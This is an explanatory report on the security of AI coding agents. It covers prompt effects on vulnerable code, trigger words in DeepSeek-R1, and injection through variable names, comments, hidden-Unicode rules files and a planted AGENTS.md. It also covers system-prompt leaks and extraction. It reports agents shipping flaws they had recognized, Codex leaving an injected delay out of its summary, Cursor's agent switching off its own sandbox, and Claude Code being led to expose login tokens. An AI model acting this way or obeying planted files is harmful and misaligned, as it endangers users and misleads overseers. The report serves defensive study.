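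Oddly, a short remark about production worked about as well as a whole file of security instructions. One flaw from the small replay suggests why. PhantomOS connects to the shopping platform Shopify, which sends back an access token that lets the application act on a merchant's behalf. The project already had a function for encrypting such tokens, but the agent's code stored them unencrypted. When Deng and colleagues had agents write this feature again, the agents made the same mistake in 17 of 24 runs, including all three with the stronger model. With the production-ready prompt, they made it in none of three runs.

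Deng and colleagues think the phrase "production-ready" pushes the agent to finish work that it would otherwise put off. The agent can also infer from the phrase that real people will use the result. Without it, the agent could reasonably read many requests as asking for a quick demonstration. Vibe coders often do want a quick demonstration, but then they put it online when it works, without ever thinking to type "production-ready". An app builder could add the phrase automatically whenever a user asks it to publish something.

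The hardening skill, which has about 85,000 installations, is more explicit. The copy on skills.sh's *Security and Hardening* (2026) page tells the agent to treat every authorization check as mandatory and to spend five minutes thinking like an attacker before writing any protections. The flaw still came back in more than one run in ten with either measure.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested security instructions on a larger number of complete applications. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements added. Among other things, the paragraph asked for proper access control so that users could act only on their own resources. For both agents, security scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with the added paragraph.

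Most of the improvement was in configuration, such as security headers and cookie settings. Since scanners mostly overlook missing ownership checks, the study doesn't show whether the sentence about access control had any effect. The benefit also seemed smaller in the more complex applications, although the evidence for that was weak.

But the paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that each application declared, and some of those packages had known vulnerabilities. Some of the additions were unnecessary. Among the Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, 95 percent of those built with the paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45 percent of those built without it. An agent told to "hash passwords" may add a password system that the application doesn't need. A requirement that fits the application, such as "only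 the customer and the accounts team may open an invoice", avoids this problem.

### Why a detailed prompt made the code worse

The professional prompt requested the same feature as the baseline prompt, but in the technical language of an experienced developer. It raised the rate from 25.7 to 45.7 percent, the largest change in the replay. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgment about security.

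Two invented prompts for the invoice route show how this could happen:

- "Let customers open their invoices."
- "Add GET /api/invoices/<id>. Look up the invoice by primary key and return it as JSON. Return 404 if it does not exist."

In the first prompt, the word "their" suggests ownership, and the agent has to infer the rest. The second prompt reads like a complete specification from someone who knows what they want, and an agent that follows it exactly writes the vulnerable route. To add an ownership condition, the agent has to go beyond its instructions.

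One flaw in the small replay was an access rule that let every logged-in user into PhantomOS's administration pages, whatever their role. It recurred in all three runs with the professional prompt and in none of the 21 runs with the other configurations. A route for tagging records in bulk also lost its login check in all three runs with that prompt, but in none of the baseline runs.

The explanation is plausible and has some independent support. Sun and colleagues found that agents copied more insecure patterns when the prompt told them to follow the project's existing style, and fewer when it told them to be careful about existing code. But the replay itself doesn't establish that literal reading is the cause. The professional prompts were also longer, which could have had its own effect. The researchers also knew which flaw they were trying to reproduce, and a detailed description of the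 original feature may have included details of its insecure design. In that case, the agent would have built what the prompt asked for, and the result would be better evidence about those prompts than about professional prompts in general.

Prompt length alone is unlikely to explain the mistakes. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) added the same 267-word text before each of 50 programming tasks for financial, health and insurance software. The text stated requirements for the finished code, such as using slow, salted hashes for passwords and ensuring that a repeated payment request does not take effect twice. All five models tested made fewer errors with the text, and when the results with and without it differed, the one with the text was better 95 times out of 100. Dhuri's automatic checks covered many of the same rules as the text, which makes a large improvement unsurprising,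 and none of them looked for a missing ownership condition. The experiment still shows that a long, detailed prompt can make code safer when it specifies the right requirements.

Andročec proposes a control that would also suit the replay, a placebo paragraph of the same length as the real one. Each of the 70 features could have four prompts:

| Prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The non-expert's request | The baseline |
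| The same request, padded to the professional prompt's length | Whether length does the damage |
| The professional prompt | Whether the original result holds |
| The professional prompt plus one sentence on who has access | Whether the missing rule does the damage |

If literal reading causes the harm, the padded request should do no worse than the baseline, and the extra sentence should remove most of the harm. Developers who have never seen the flaw would have to write several professional prompts for each feature, to keep out any insecure details from the original.

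No one has run this test yet, but under either explanation it is fairly safe to advise developers who specify the address, the query and the response to also specify who may use them.

### Recognizing a flaw and shipping it

Deng and colleagues also read the agents' traces, which record what an agent wrote and did on the way to its final code. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, or 21 percent, the agent showed that it had recognized the risk. It shipped the flaw anyway. In the smaller replay, agents had often turned the risk into a warning or a recommendation in a comment, much like this invented one:

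```python
# NOTE: restrict this to the invoice's owner in production
invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
```

The comment is about as long as the condition it recommends. It is at least useful to a professional who reviews the code, but a restaurant owner using an app builder will never see it.

In the other 344 runs, the agent gave no sign of having noticed, though it may still have been able to recognize the problem. In the C and C++ part of their study, Sun and colleagues asked agents that had just reproduced a known flaw whether their code contained any bugs. They also checked how often the agents had mentioned the flaw unprompted when they finished the task.

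| Model | Found the flaw when asked (%) | Warned without being asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 11.8 |

The models could usually find the flaw moments after writing it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, calls this the knowledge-actuation gap and treats it as the field's central problem. Models generally understand secure coding when asked about it, but fail to apply much of that knowledge when they write code. However, Sun and colleagues questioned the agents only about flawed code, so an agent that reports a flaw in everything would score well despite being a poor reviewer.

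These results seem to conflict with the larger replay, in which asking the agent to review its own work made almost no difference. But Sun and colleagues asked a separate question once the agent had finished and had nothing else to do, whereas the replay put the self-check prompt in the feature request. Sun's flaws also involved unsafe use of memory, where the error is in the code in front of the model, while noticing a missing ownership check requires the model to think of another user, such as Bob. An agent told to review its changes may simply confirm that the feature works, as the reviewers did in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Running the replay again with the review as a separate step would show which of these differences matters.

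Deng and colleagues recommend that agents treat a recognized risk as unfinished work. The harness could help by refusing to close a task while the agent's notes contain an unresolved warning, just as it already keeps an agent working while tests fail. At best, this would have caught the 90 runs that contained a warning, but not the remaining 344, which had none.

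## When wording or a planted file makes the code less safe

The prompts in that replay described the feature the agent had to build. A model also responds to text that has little or nothing to do with its task, such as a customer's name in the system prompt, the variable names in a neighbouring file, or a page of guidelines that a stranger put in the project folder.

The wording of a prompt or a planted file can lead an AI coding tool to write unsafe code or take unsafe actions. Unsafe code causes harm later, when the application is online and someone exploits it, while an unsafe action, such as installing malware, harms the developer immediately.

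### Political terms in DeepSeek-R1's system prompt

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. R1's weights are public, so CrowdStrike, an American security company, could run the model itself, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

1. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and cryptography.
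2. They started from the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a customer, a place or both, for example "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". They tried 121 configurations.
3. They sent every combination of task and system prompt five times. This gave 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 in total.
4. Another language model rated the security of each response from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A person scored 85 of the responses by the same rules, and against those scores the model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

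The additions had no bearing on the tasks, since a stored password needs the same protection wherever the system is used. Without any addition, 19 percent of R1's responses were vulnerable. When the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system, 27.2 percent had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the baseline.

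That pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks. With 250 responses each, it amounts to 68 vulnerable answers against about 48, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly three times in a hundred. CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations, so a few gaps of that size would probably turn up even if none of the words mattered. The broader pattern is more convincing because it involves topics that anyone would have predicted to affect a Chinese model. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans).

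The researchers also asked R1 for a whole web application, in a prompt about Uyghurs that contained several of the trigger terms. R1 produced a sign-up form, a database with properly hashed passwords and a panel for managing accounts. It all worked, but R1 had never written the code that checks whether a visitor is logged in. In Python, the panel's route would look something like this:

```python
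@app.get("/admin")
def admin_panel():
    return render_template("admin.html", users=User.query.all())
```

The route doesn't check for a login or the administrator role, so anyone who opens the address gets the list of users. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all in 35 percent of the versions. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead. CrowdStrike gives no count of flaws for the fan club site, so the comparison illustrates the difference more than it measures it.

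### Why the terms might matter

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions because Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values". R1 may have learned from this training to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad and to respond badly in general. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

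CrowdStrike's suggestion relies on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow subject changes how it behaves on unrelated ones. In the best-known experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving hostile answers to ordinary questions. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training affects the code a model writes.

R1 treats some of these names differently. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of the refused cases, the reasoning R1 wrote before answering contained a detailed plan for the code. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must come from the model's own training. But refusing a request and writing worse code could have different causes.

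Another, less political explanation is that a language model produces code that fits its context. If its training text connects a group mainly with small volunteer websites, or industrial control systems with old software, the model may imitate the less careful code found there. The published figures can't rule this out. The 27.2 percent result combines "industrial control system" with "Tibet", and CrowdStrike does not give the rate for the control system alone. CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "run by the Islamic State" but does not publish the result, which would help show whether R1 reacts to Chinese politics or to any name with bad associations.

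CrowdStrike saw the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter model on R1's responses. A company could therefore get such a bias from a model that didn't originate with DeepSeek. R1 is almost two years old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models. CrowdStrike suspects that other models also have trigger words. R1's political trigger words were easy to guess, but nobody knows which other words to test.

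### Variable names and comments

An attacker can also choose the wording that a coding agent reads. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took Python files from 31 popular GitHub projects, removed lines that security scanners had flagged, and had coding agents fill the gaps. They kept only files where ten attempts never produced the flaw they were looking for. Then they renamed variables and functions to hint at an insecure way of writing the missing part. The renamed files worked as before and contained no instructions or vulnerable code.

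The table gives the share of usable attempts in which the agent then wrote the targeted flaw. The researchers also tried random names and neutral ones for comparison.

| Harness | Neutral names (%) | Random names (%) | Misleading names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| Claude Code | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 7.1 | 24.7 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Aider | 8.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
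| OpenHands | 1.3 | 10.4 | 23.4 |

All six harnesses ran the same Qwen model here, so the rows for Claude Code and Codex are not results for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. Chang and colleagues selected original files that had a rate of zero, so random names are a fairer comparison. The rate was 13 to 36 percentage points higher with misleading names than with random ones.

The targeted flaws were command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and unsafe loading of stored data. Nobody has tested whether names can make an agent leave out an ownership check. It seems plausible, and it could happen without an attacker, since a developer might well give a variable a name that wrongly implies the user has permission.

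A comment in the code can even contain an instruction. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) had ten small open models complete code that included a comment with a request for something insecure. Depending on the model, 77 to 92 percent of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 2 to 5 percent in ordinary programming tasks. The two sets of tasks were different, so the comments may not account for the whole gap, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

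The study also includes a single example from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused when asked directly for code that would let users set their own administrator attributes, but wrote the code when the same request appeared as a "TODO" comment in a file it was completing. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data, which David C also described.

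### Rules files that change the code

Other coding tools have their own versions of CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file. Cursor, an AI code editor, reads "rules" from a folder in the project, and GitHub Copilot has a similar feature. Developers copy rules files from public collections, much as they copy code.

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reports that the security company Pillar Security hid instructions in a file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages. The company used Unicode characters that a screen does not display but a model can still read. When the researchers asked for a simple HTML page, the assistant added a script from an outside site, which in a real attack would run in every visitor's browser. According to SC Media, both Cursor and Copilot did this, and neither mentioned the script in its reply.

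A rules file stays in the project, so it affects every later session for everyone who works there. It often survives when someone copies the project to start a new one. Karliner warns that attackers could also use hidden rules to make the tool write login checks with subtle gaps. Pillar demonstrated only the script and gives no success rate, so this shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

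At first, Cursor said that users bore the risk, and GitHub said that users must review Copilot's suggestions before accepting them. A careful reviewer could have spotted an unfamiliar script in a short HTML page but couldn't have read the invisible text that caused it, and vibe coders often don't read the page's code. On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

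Codex and several other agents read a similar file called AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious software library wrote one while Codex was setting up a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code in the project. That is true, but the delay was in the developer's own source code and would remain there even after someone removed the library.

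Unsafe guidance can carry over from one project to the next, because some chatbots store notes about a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) identifies 17 programming requests that ChatGPT handled safely until the researchers put an insecure preference into its memory, and 14 such requests for Gemini.

### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

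In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported that its monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, not from the project's code or another package, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

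A website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems require confirmation before running a program from the internet, but they don't treat a text file as a program. An agent that starts in the folder may still read the file as its instructions.

The file was aimed at Codex. In more than 90 percent of attempts in Forever's tests, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package before starting on the user's task, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of the tests used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions ran the attacker's command in every project.

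The file is 13 kilobytes long and reads like dull engineering guidelines. Forever's researchers say this helps the attack succeed, because Codex refuses a short request to install the same package. Whether the agent refuses therefore depends partly on how suspicious the text looks, which the attacker controls.

The researchers then wrote their own file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. They eventually succeeded with a quite different attack, in which they got the agent to change its settings to send its traffic through a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The traffic included the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of the tests, they could also run their own commands during the same session.

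The two percentages can't be used to rank the products. Criminals wrote the Codex file to install malware, researchers wrote the Claude Code file to redirect traffic, and nobody has reported testing both products with equally well-adapted versions of one attack. The percentages also don't measure the security of the code that either agent writes. An agent could follow the instructions in the Downloads file and still put the ownership condition in every invoice route.

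Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. It advises them to stop, and not to let an agent use an instruction file they did not write until they have read it. The researchers believe that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. But the design is still partly at fault, because the harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads or show the user any that had appeared since the last session.

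### What "Yes, I trust this folder" covers

Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders the user trusts, but the Downloads folder counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Other tools ask users whether they trust a project when they open it, and the tools' makers rely on the answer when deciding what counts as a vulnerability.

The disagreement over these prompts became public with another of Forever's findings, that the browsers built into several coding tools could let a file in a malicious project read the rest of the user's disk. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports and pointed to the prompt that asks whether the user trusts the project folder, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Forever's Gal Weizman answered that a coding tool is unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'",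 and that the prompt therefore protects nobody.

The vendors have a reasonable starting point, because software projects routinely contain scripts that run when a developer builds or tests them, so opening a stranger's project has always required some trust. A tool that assumed every file was hostile could do almost no work. Weizman gives no figures on how many people accept.

But the prompts give users little to base a decision on. The security company Adversa AI examined four tools that start helper programs listed in a project's own files. These helpers can run with the developer's full permissions before the model has read anything. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes what each tool tells the user beforehand:

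| Tool | What the trust prompt says about helper programs |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Lists them by name |
| Cursor CLI | Mentions them in general terms |
| Claude Code | Asks only whether the user created or trusts the project |
| Copilot CLI | Does not mention them |

All four preselect "yes". An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code, and it let users trust the folder with the helpers switched off, but Anthropic removed that option. When Claude Code runs on a server that tests changes automatically, it shows no prompt, even if the change comes from an outsider.

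Attackers already use project files this way. Google Cloud describes a malicious Cursor settings file, packaged as a coding challenge, that Google's threat researchers linked to a known group. Security software failed to detect it for several days.

The problem in the Downloads case would remain even if every user read the prompt carefully. A user might sensibly trust the folder on Monday, but a website could add an instruction file on Tuesday that the user never had a chance to judge. If the tool asked again when a new instruction file appeared, and showed its text, the user could judge that file. The question would also come up rarely enough that people might read it.

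### What a stronger security prompt can do

Another defence is to tell the agent to be careful. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on a coding assistant made of several cooperating agents. They gave every agent about 500 tokens of security guidelines and compared the assistant's resistance to attacks with and without the guidelines.

| Attack | Scenarios | Succeeded without guidelines (%) | Succeeded with guidelines (%) |
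|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | More than 150 | 19.48 | 2.60 |
| Several messages | 32 | 75.00 | 46.88 |

For single messages, this is a large improvement from a short piece of text. Against attacks spread over several messages, the guidelines reduced successes from 24 to 15 out of 32, so almost half still worked. The successful attacks tended to present the harmful request as part of a normal programming job, and a coding assistant can't refuse all such jobs.

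Other research has found the same weakness in longer conversations. *RedCoder* (2025) used a series of messages to lead small code models to write vulnerable code. A filter that checked each message separately made almost no difference because no single message looked harmful. A filter that checked the whole conversation helped somewhat. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested general safety, not programming specifically. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 percent of the time with one message and 24.68 percent with several. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 2.19 and 11.16 percent.

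Even 2.6 percent is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers can choose their scenarios. Someone who finds one that works can reuse it on every installation with the same guidelines, and can study those guidelines if the system prompt leaks. Roshan and Nagesh found that breaking the hardened assistant took more effort and more messages, which will put off some attackers, but planting the same file in many places takes little extra effort.

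Their attackers also wrote to the assistant in a chat, whereas someone who plants a file never talks to it, so the results may not carry over to planted files. Chang and colleagues tried a security reminder against their misleading variable names. It did not reliably prevent the flaws, which is understandable because a reminder to ignore suspicious instructions doesn't help when the file contains none.

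A security prompt is still worth including, as the words "production-ready" were in the replay, because it takes little effort to add and makes both accidents and attacks less frequent. The agent also needs limits that do not depend on a model, such as running without credentials for the live database.

Such limits work only if the agent can't remove them. In one of Forever's browser tests, Cursor's sandbox blocked a command that the agent had taken from a web page. The agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

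Even a sandbox that works perfectly does not protect against unsafe code. Pillar's outside script and R1's open administration panel were both text in a file that the assistant had permission to write, and they would do their damage on the live site, where the agent's sandbox no longer applies. Automatic screening catches some of this code, but the best single method that Munir and colleagues tried missed about a third of the vulnerable completions.

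## How the hidden instructions of Windsurf, Claude Code and Codex became public

The system prompts of the best-known coding agents are easy to find online. Their makers have some reason to keep the security guidelines private, because an attacker who has read them can look for ways around them. Anyone with Windsurf's program file could find prompt text in it with an ordinary search. Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code, but its prompts had already been readable for months. A supposed leak from Codex in September 2026 was probably mostly text that OpenAI's software saves on users' computers.

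### Windsurf's story about a sick mother

Windsurf is an AI code editor, and a company called Codeium made it at the time. In February 2025, Simon Willison heard that it had an odd system prompt, installed it, and searched one of its program files. Without the long folder name, the command was:

```
strings language_server_macos_arm | rg cancer
```

The first half prints every run of readable characters in the file, and the second keeps only the lines that contain "cancer". A compiled program consists mostly of machine instructions, but the sentences it displays or sends usually stay in the file as ordinary text, so Willison didn't have to break any protection or trick the model.

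The search found a prompt that cast the model as an expert coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment", Willison reports in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*. In the prompt, someone had killed the coder's predecessor for not checking its work, and Codeium would pay $1 billion for a task done well and without unnecessary changes. Developers had often used threats and rewards like these a couple of years earlier to get better answers, but Willison had assumed that newer models no longer needed them.

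Andy Zhang, an engineer at Windsurf, replied that the text was "purely for r&d" and that no production feature used it, including Cascade, Windsurf's coding agent. Willison's search proves that Codeium shipped the prompt to its customers, but not that Windsurf ever sent it with a customer's request, because a program may contain text that it never sends. To check Zhang's claim, someone would have had to record Windsurf's requests to its server and look for the prompt in them.

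### The source map in Claude Code 2.1.88

Claude Code's developers write it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Before a release, another program combines the files and shortens the code, which programmers call minifying. Here is an invented function before and after:

```typescript
// Ask first: a tester lost files this way
function needsApproval(command: string) {
  return command.startsWith("rm ")
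}
```

```javascript
function a(b){return b.startsWith("rm ")}
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the short one has lost the comment and the meaningful names. If it crashes, the error message refers to a position in the short code, which is little help to the developers. They use a source map to find the matching line in the original:

```json
{
  "version": 3,
  "file": "cli.js",
  "sources": ["src/permissions.ts"],
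  "sourcesContent": ["// Ask first: a tester lost ..."],
  "mappings": "..."
}
```

A map that includes the optional `sourcesContent` field contains the original code itself. A map without the field may be fairly harmless, but Penligent, a security company, points out that it can also lead to a place where the original can be downloaded.

On 31 March 2026, the researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm included its source map. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) says the map pointed to a ZIP archive of the source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, while the blog AkitaOnRails (2026) says such maps contain every original file. Both may be right, since the map was 59.8 MB (VentureBeat, 2026), large enough to hold all the code. Either way, anyone could obtain about 512,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. *Inside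 Claude Code* reports that developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic withdrew the package.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Unlike Lovable, Anthropic did not expose its users' chats, so its statement fairly describes the effect on customers. The leak was still a security lapse for Anthropic, its second in a week. Fortune (2026) had just reported that the company left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

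Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed the release process rather than any individual. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* takes its title from his explanation. Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a tool that creates source maps unless the developer turns them off. Some people suspected that a known bug in Bun was the cause, but Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, said the bug affected a different part of the software.

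Claude Code's source had also leaked this way before. Axios counts two such leaks in just over a year, while CodePawl, in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map*, counts at least three. After the first, in February 2025, Anthropic quickly removed the file from npm, but someone recovered a copy from a text editor's undo history. A mistake the company had already corrected came back in a later release, as with Lovable's public projects. InfoQ lists several standard precautions, such as excluding files that end in `.map` or listing a package's contents before publishing it. A release script that blocks any package containing a source map would work even if nobody remembered the earlier leak.

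A more dangerous event, unrelated to the source map, happened on the same day. For about three hours, npm offered malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript package that Claude Code uses, containing a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. InfoQ warns that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code during those hours may have downloaded it.

### What the source map added

Minifying removes comments and shortens names, but it has to leave text in quotation marks unchanged. The `"rm "` in the invented function is the same in both versions. A system prompt also stays the same, because the model needs its full wording. Claude Code's prompts were therefore readable in every ordinary release. One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to the headlines for this reason, saying that anyone who really wanted the prompts already had them.

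The software company Piebald began collecting Claude Code's prompts well before the leak. It runs a script on each new version and publishes the prompts within minutes. By 17 April 2026, its changelog covered 157 versions. In October 2025, Willison instead intercepted the prompt as Claude Code sent it to Anthropic.

The leak revealed much about the program around the prompts. The original names and file structure let outsiders see how Claude Code divides its work among about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks. They found dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released, including KAIROS, a mode in which the agent keeps working in the background while the user is away. They could also read the developers' comments, which exist only in the original code. According to VentureBeat, a developer noted in one comment that version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara made false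 claims 29 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for version 4.

The prompt that attracted the most attention was for "Undercover Mode", which Claude Code uses when it contributes to public software projects. It instructs the model to keep internal information, such as codenames and unreleased version numbers, out of the messages that accompany its changes, and includes the line "Do not blow your cover." Many people found this funny given the leak. The instruction applied to what the model wrote and had no effect on which files Anthropic put in the npm package.

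### The 294,000 characters from Codex

On 22 September 2026, an X user called @elder_plinius posted what they described as the complete system prompt and tool definitions for GPT-6 Sol in Codex. The text was 294,000 characters long and filled 1,902 lines. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, compared the leak to the publication of Coca-Cola's secret formula, but also quoted unimpressed readers. One said that the text came from local files and that traces of it were in the official Codex repository. Another said that getting the text only required running mitmproxy, a program for inspecting network traffic.

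OpenAI had published much of this kind of material. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, it calls the command-line version of Codex "fully open-source" and recommends its standard prompt as a starting point for companies building their own agents. In September 2025, Willison (2025) recommended reading the prompt for GPT-5-Codex and linked to a comparison with the longer prompt for other models. Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* lists prompt files for five older models in version 0.152.0 of the command-line program. In April 2026, journalists found what looked like the entire prompt for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's GitHub page, according to Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*. The text forbade the model to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

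The objection about local files also has good support, and some of it comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training had accidentally rewarded the model for metaphors about such creatures. For users who liked them, the company supplied a command that does the following:

1. It opens `models_cache.json`, a file in the user's Codex folder.
2. It copies the field `base_instructions` for GPT-5.5.
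3. It deletes every line that contains the word "goblins".
4. It starts Codex with the remaining lines as the model's instructions.

The command works only because the instructions are in that file as plain text. The user can replace them as well as read them.

The GPT-6 Sol text seems to come from a file of the same kind. ITHome quotes the section name `model_messages.confirmation_policies.browser_use`, and the Codex configuration that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes for its own models also keeps its instruction template in a field called `model_messages`. The official GPT-5.1 prompt also contains two instructions that ITHome highlights, to search files with the program `rg` before trying slower ones and to keep working until the task is complete.

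Encryption protects Codex's traffic from outsiders, but the user controls the computer at one end. Users who want to inspect the traffic set their computer to trust mitmproxy's certificate. Codex then connects to mitmproxy as if it were OpenAI's server, and mitmproxy records each request, which can contain thousands of words of instructions, before passing it on.

This evidence does not prove that all 294,000 characters were already public. The commenters offered no line-by-line comparison, and ITHome is unreliable on details, since it calls the model both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol. The text is about twelve times as long as the GPT-5.1 prompt file, and ITHome says it includes templates, temporary instruction files and four modes for confirming actions. It is therefore probably a collection of everything Codex might send in different situations, more than any single session would use. Calling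 it a leak is misleading, because OpenAI saves the text on its customers' computers and tells them how to edit it.

Bolin explained that OpenAI's server adds a system message at the start of the prompt. That message would not appear in the local files or the recorded requests, so if the posted text came from those sources, it was not quite the complete prompt either.

### Prompts that the model gives away

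Outsiders can read text that a company adds on its server only by getting it from the model. This method was already in use by May 2023, when Marvin von Hagen got GitHub's Copilot Chat to print its rules and posted them, including a rule that the chatbot must refuse to discuss its rules.

The method still works on some newer tools. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) obtained hidden instructions from all six coding agents they tested, with at least some of the models each agent offers.

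Public collections bring together prompts obtained in all these ways. The largest, Lucas Valbuena's, covered more than 25 products by July 2026, including Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, Replit and Claude Code. *The Repo With 142k Stars Collecting Every AI Coding Tool's System Prompt* (Galstian, 2026) describes it as a useful library for people who build agents. Galstian writes for Augment Code, whose own tool definitions are in the collection.

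The collection's 142,000 GitHub stars show that many people found it interesting, but they don't measure its accuracy. It mixes leaked prompts with ones that companies published themselves. Galstian advises treating each entry as a snapshot. The Cursor prompt, for example, dated from November 2025 and was already eight months old.

### How to check a supposed leak

A language model asked for its system prompt may produce plausible but invented text. The usual test is to ask again in a new session, preferably with different wording, because invented text tends to vary. In July 2025, Willison tried several approaches on ChatGPT's study mode and got the same result each time, which was good evidence that the text was real.

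Agreement can also arise when an older version of the prompt is already on the internet, because the model may have learned it in training or found it through a web search. Willison ran into this problem with Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's model. A user seemed to have extracted its prompt, but Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* notes that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4.

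Information the model could not have learned in training can help confirm that a hidden prompt exists. In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's programming interface, without any system prompt. The model gave the correct date, so OpenAI must have been adding its own text. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a longer version of this text, which began with the date and contained a setting for "oververbosity". Willison couldn't reproduce it but thought it was probably accurate, because "oververbosity" had appeared in earlier ChatGPT leaks. The date is stronger evidence than the word, since GPT-5 could have learned the word from an old leak in its training data.

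The best way to check a leaked system prompt is to compare it with the vendor's official text for the same product. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat applications, but these are separate from Claude Code's. Official text can also be incomplete. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed several lines in its system prompt. Willison found that one of those lines had never appeared in the prompts xAI published on GitHub.

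Two genuine copies of a prompt may also differ. Piebald found that Claude Code assembles its system prompt from more than 110 pieces of text, many of which it adds only in certain circumstances. One piece, of 285 tokens, is about an old version of Windows PowerShell, and another, of 1,042 tokens, is for a mode that teaches the user to program. A Windows user and a Mac user in learning mode could each extract a real prompt and wrongly conclude that the other's was fake. Codex uses different instructions for different models.

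Someone who wanted to check an alleged Claude Code prompt could proceed like this:

1. Find out the version, model, operating system and settings that it supposedly came from.
2. Install that version and search its files for an unusual sentence from the text.
3. If the sentence is there, record a request to see whether the program sends it.
4. If it is not there, ask the model in several new sessions with web search turned off.

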